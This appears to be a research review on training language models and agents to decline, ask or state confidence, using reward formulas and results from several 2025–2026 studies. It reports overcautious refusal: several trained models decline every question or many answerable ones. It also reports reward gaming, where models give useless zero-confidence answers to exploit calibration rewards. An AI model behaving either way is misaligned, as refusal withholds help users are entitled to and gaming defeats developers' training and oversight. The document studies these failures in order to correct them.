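*AgentAbstain* gives an agent the same credit for refusing as for asking a question, but the two are rarely equally useful. Suppose a user tells an agent, "If Maria approved the budget yesterday, pay the deposit for the venue." The agent doesn't know whether she did. It could look for the minutes, ask the user, assume she did, or stop.

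Let p be the chance that the assumption is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and q the cost of asking, including the interruption and delay. If the user can give a reliable answer, going ahead is better than asking only when

(1 − p)L < q

Suppose a question takes £5 worth of the user's time, the deposit is £2,000 and non-refundable, and Maria approves 95% of budgets. If the user had asked only for a draft announcement of the booking, a wrong assumption would lead to perhaps £10 worth of rewriting.

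| Task | Loss if the assumption is wrong | Average loss from going ahead | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the deposit | £2,000 | £100 | £5 |
| Draft the announcement | £10 | £0.50 | £5 |

Before paying, the agent should ask whether Maria approved the budget. It should write the draft straight away and state at the top that it assumes she did. Stating the assumption helps because the user will read the draft before sending it. Stating it after making the payment would be honest but would not reverse the payment.

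For the deposit, the agent should go ahead without asking only if p is above 99.75%. To apply that threshold, it would have to distinguish a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance, and the experiments on models' self-knowledge give no reason to expect that much precision. A fixed rule to confirm large irreversible payments is therefore safer than relying on the agent's own estimate.

Looking up the answer may be cheaper than asking. If a search costs c, asking costs q, and the search has a chance s of settling the matter, the agent should search first whenever c is less than s × q. Suppose asking costs £5, a search costs 10p, and there is a 60% chance that the minutes are in a shared folder. Searching first and asking only if necessary then costs £2.10 on average. In one *AgentAbstain* task, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave a traveller's booking reference to a tool that needed an internal reservation number,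 received an error and gave up. Ten other models looked up the number and finished the job.

Stopping is better when the agent can't find the answer and nobody can supply it in time, or when it lacks a tool the task requires. It should then leave the deposit unpaid and say why, so that the user can still act. The venue may go to someone else in the meantime, and if that loss would be large, the agent should quickly hand the decision to a person.

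Under this reasoning, an agent should hold back more readily when an action would change something than when it only has to write a report. But among tasks where the models that Liu and colleagues tested should have held back, they did so on 58.5% of those that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Ratings may contribute to this, since raters who see only the next reply tend to undervalue questions and don't see the later consequences of a wrong payment.

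## Rewards that pay a model for admitting a gap

When a question has a known answer, a developer can design the reward to encourage a model to admit when it doesn't know. One way is to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a right one. Another is to have the model state its confidence in its answer and score that confidence against whether the answer was correct.

### A price for "I don't know"

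Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earns a. An answer with chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering pays when

p > (1 + a)/2

If a is 0, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a is 0.5, the threshold rises to 75%, and if a is −0.5, it falls to 25%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a three-way reward that is positive for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and negative for a wrong answer. The questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each, and a larger model checked the answers against reference answers. As in Judge-Then-Solve, training compares a group of replies to each question. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gives a wrong reply and an admission of ignorance the same score, so the model learns nothing from the difference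 between them. The three-way reward scores the admission higher, so training favours it over the wrong reply.

The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with the web pages supplied.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten targets | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward, a = −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
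| Three-way reward, a = 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way reward, a = 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The three-way reward with a = 0 more than halved the wrong answers. About a third of that drop came from extra right answers and the rest from admissions of not knowing. The share of right answers was 3.7 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. Without web pages, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%.

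The last three rows also suggest how closely the model followed its thresholds. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 of wrong ones. If the two models were otherwise alike, about 63% of the removed answers were right, which is between the 50% and 75% thresholds, as it should be. When a rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the removed answers were right, and a model following the 25% threshold would already have declined most of those.

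Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value for a, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives an admission 0. If an admission were worth half a right answer, the model trained with a = 0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with a = 0 would score 49.2.

They also tried adding labels to the reward. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the questions that the model never got right, then rewarded it for admitting that it didn't know the answers to those. This lowered the score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned. *KARL* (2026) and *TIAR* (2026) avoid outdated labels by estimating what the model knows from its current replies. In *TIAR*, an admission earns 1 if all the current attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

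A developer can also set a threshold by accident. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about facts at a particular time, such as whom an actress was married to in 1966. Some of the questions have no answer, and on those "No Answer" earns 1. On the others, an exact answer earns 2, because it scores for both an exact match and overlapping words. If a model estimates a 60% chance that a question has no answer and a 40% chance of answering it exactly, the expected reward is 0.6 for declining and 0.8 for answering, so the reward encourages it to answer even though the question probably has no answer.

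### When a model declines everything

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied a reward on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions. Without the extra option, Granite had answered 46.8% correctly and Qwen 67.5%.

| "I don't know" earns | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
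|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of −0.5, declining never earns more on average than a random choice among four options, so it makes sense that neither model declined. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and 82% of the answers it still gave were right. But its right answers fell by 19.5 points, so it declined about 29% of the questions it could have answered correctly. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

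When a was 0.3, Granite declined every question, although that was not its best policy. When a was 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the 65% threshold for answering at 0.3. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports the same collapse in a search agent, which refused 99.9% of questions when given a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model answers a share s of the time, training pushes on its tendency to answer with a strength proportional to s(1 − s). That factor is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at s = 0.01. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model should pull a silent model back towards answering, but the same factor weakens it too. The average reward rises towards zero as the model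 makes fewer mistakes, so the training curve looks like progress. In a live test, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion weights stopped answering questions it could still solve.

Their proof requires, among other things, that answering every question gives a lower reward than declining every question. Granite's results fit this condition well. Answering everything would have given it an average reward of 0.468 − 0.532 = −0.064 per question. It declined most questions when the reward for declining was higher than that, and few or none when it was lower. Answering everything would have given Qwen 0.35, more than the 0.3 for declining, and Qwen did not collapse. But the condition is not sufficient, because Llama also lost points on CRAG without web pages and still answered more than half the questions after training.

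Che and colleagues found another problem with the common practice of dividing each group's scores by their spread. Suppose a model writes eight replies, seven of them "I don't know" and one an answer, and a wrong answer loses 9 points. After the division, a right answer counts as +2.65 and a wrong one as −2.65, because the division keeps only the sign of that answer's score, not its size. The developer meant the model to answer only when it was 90% sure, but training pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

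Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change what training maximises. For each question, their method raises

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model should avoid errors. The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so training keeps pushing a silent model to try again. The formula has a price. If an attempt succeeds with chance p, and p is below c, the best policy is still to attempt the question (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c at 0.8 and p at 0.5, the model should guess on 40% of its tries.

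Researchers trained one model on mathematics at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced right answers by 3.1 percentage points. A smaller model trained with an ordinary reward that gave 0.4 for declining learned to decline every problem.

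### Scoring the stated confidence

In the repair that Che and colleagues propose, the model always answers and states its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models in this way, with a method called RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its doubts and gives a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

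R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

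| Stated confidence | Average reward if p = 0.3 | Average reward if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

Both the squaring and the separate point for a right answer matter. If the reward subtracted the plain distance between q and y, a model with a 30% chance of being right would do best by reporting zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that two recently proposed rewards don't guarantee honest confidence either. Without the point for being right, a model can get a perfect score by giving a useless answer with zero confidence, and Damani's model did this when rewarded for calibration alone.

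A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, has a similar weakness. Even with the extra point for a right answer, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. In a small prediction game, the model trained on this reward stopped making real predictions. This did not happen on ordinary questions, where the model did only slightly worse than the one trained on squared error.

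The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares results on complete HotpotQA questions with the average over six other tests of general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across ten confidence bands.

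| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: right | Other tests: calibration error | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate model that judges its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

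RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The separate judge came close there, but RLCR was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the other tests. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with a calibration error on mathematics of 0.10 under RLCR and 0.26 under the right-or-wrong reward. With Qwen3 8B, a newer model, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

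RLCR's calibration error varied widely across the other tests. It was 0.06 on trivia, 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got 12% right, and 0.30 on common-sense questions, where it got 91% right. If the model was consistently too confident on SimpleQA and too cautious on the common-sense questions, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, so it adjusted to the difficulty of the questions, but by far too little.

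Researchers have also compared the two kinds of reward. The results conflict, but each method did better on the task it was trained for. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with a reward for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, ten times that of RLCR. But they did not let the model abstain, and they asked it for a confidence that it had never learned to give. On mathematics, Arora and colleagues' method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than an RLCR model that withheld answers below a chosen confidence.

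### Self-knowledge or a surface rule

A model trained in either way might estimate its own chance of being right, or might follow a rule such as "decline questions about obscure people". Most tests can't tell the two apart, because models do know less about obscure people. These questions could:

| Question | A model that tracks its own knowledge | A model that declines obscure names |
|---|---|---|
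| An obscure botanist whose birthday the model has stored | Answers | Declines |
| A paper by a famous researcher whose papers it can't recall | Declines | Answers |
| The latest winner of a famous prize, announced after its training data ends | Declines | Answers |
| A mathematics problem with no names in it | Declines if it would fail | Has nothing to go on |

To find examples for the first two rows, researchers would have to sample the model's answers before training. They could then compare how often the trained model declines to answer questions about obscure subjects and about famous subjects that it knows equally well. Wei, Jha, Damani and their colleagues don't report this comparison.

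On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Wei and colleagues' model declined to answer 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the other 15.5%. They take this as evidence that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. But the questions were hard for every version of the model they tested, so a model could have recognised them by their general difficulty.

One of Damani's examples looks more like reliance on familiarity. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with a confidence of 0.25, and one reason in its analysis was that the person was "not a well-known figure". The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave another wrong name with full confidence. The low confidence was useful, but the same reasoning would have cast doubt on the real winner if she was little known. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model seems to have learned something more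 specific, since part of its skill was probably detecting missing text. Its AUROC was 0.80 when some questions lacked the paragraphs they needed and 0.69 when all the paragraphs were present.

Jha's experiments give a hint about how a model comes to choose which questions to decline. Before reinforcement learning, one copy of Granite went through fine-tuning in which 30% of the answers, picked at random, were "I don't know". With a = 0, the two copies then declined about equally often:

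| Granite, a = 0 | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Random "I don't know" labels first | 13% | 14% | 73% |

The first copy got 71% of its answers right. The second got 48% right, about what Granite scored when it answered everything. The second copy had apparently learned to decline often but not when to decline, like the models that Kang and colleagues trained on randomly placed labels. With so few test questions, the difference between the two copies could be due to chance.

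Calibration can also improve while a model gets worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on calibrated confidence made a model less overconfident overall, cutting calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.47 to 0.25. But AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Combining this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning gave better results than either alone.

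### Tests in new domains

Wei and colleagues trained their Llama model only on CRAG, but it also made fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions. When the model was given documents, its wrong answers on HotpotQA fell from 49.0% to 14.9%, and its right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On MuSiQue, a harder set that requires several linked facts, the model declined 69% of the questions. It got just under half of the rest right, so it would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

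The models were also tested on school mathematics problems, which were further from their training data. The untrained model could solve 83% of them. The model fine-tuned on rewritten targets solved only 2.4% and declined 91.3%, so it had evidently learned to decline far too broadly. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%, so it kept its mathematical ability and did not refuse indiscriminately. But it had not learned to recognise many of its mistakes in mathematics, since it declined only about one in six of the problems it failed to solve, compared with more than half on CRAG.

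Arora and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to *AbstentionBench*. As the instruction became more cautious, their model's F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 to 0.677. F1 combines the share of questions calling for abstention that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. Qwen's instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.590. The improvement is encouraging, but a model can raise its F1 by declining more often. If half the questions called for abstention, a model that declined every question would score 0.667.

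*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Abstain-R1, the small model that had learned to name missing information, on questions with retrieved documents, which its training had not included. It scored 87.7% on the benchmark's measure of correct abstention while attempting 73.1% of the questions, so the trained behaviour carried over. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger general model, had the same score but attempted 78.7% of the questions.

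The available result on events after the training data ends comes from models trained without these rewards. On *AbstentionBench*'s questions about such events, models that answered more questions correctly tended to be worse at abstaining. The same questions would be a good test for models trained with the rewards, especially questions about new facts on familiar subjects, where there is no unfamiliar name to signal the gap.

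The wording of a prompt can also trigger refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave models "Unknown" as an option, then removed it and repeated the questions they had declined. The models got about 66% of these right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had declined, they nearly always attributed this to the question. Jha's prompt offered a similar option, which may have caused some of the refusals in that experiment. Researchers can check by making a trained model answer the questions it declined. If it declines for lack of knowledge, it should do much worse on those than on the questions it chose to answer.

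*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a fuller version of this check. It records a model's confidence in its answer, then measures how well that confidence predicts abstention after controlling for the question's general difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easy the fact is to look up. Running the analysis before and after reward training would show whether the model had come to rely more on its own confidence or on these other features.

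### Questions without an answer key

All these rewards depend on a checker that decides whether an answer is right, and a poor one can ruin the training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that judged answers with a simple rule, Llama learned to decline nearly everything and no longer got any questions right. The rule probably rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made answering look riskier than it was.

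Much of the help people want, such as judging whether the evidence in a report supports its recommendation or wording a difficult letter, cannot be checked against a correct answer. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six earlier methods of training models to abstain, including TruthRL and Abstain-R1, and notes that all of them use tasks with a checkable answer or a premise that is clearly missing. It tries to train models to judge whether evidence is sufficient when there is no formal answer, but relies largely on other models' ratings. Such a reward brings back the problem with ratings, because the rater may not know what the model does not know.

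Even when an answer can be checked, these rewards can train a model to guess when it should ask. Suppose Maria approves 95% of budgets, and a user asks whether she approved this one. Under the three-way reward, "yes" scores 0.9 on average and admitting ignorance scores 0. Under RLCR, "yes" with a calibrated confidence of 95% also scores about 0.9. Neither method rewards asking to see the minutes, because each training episode ends with the model's first reply. If a simulated user could supply the minutes and the developer scored the final answer, asking would score close to 1.
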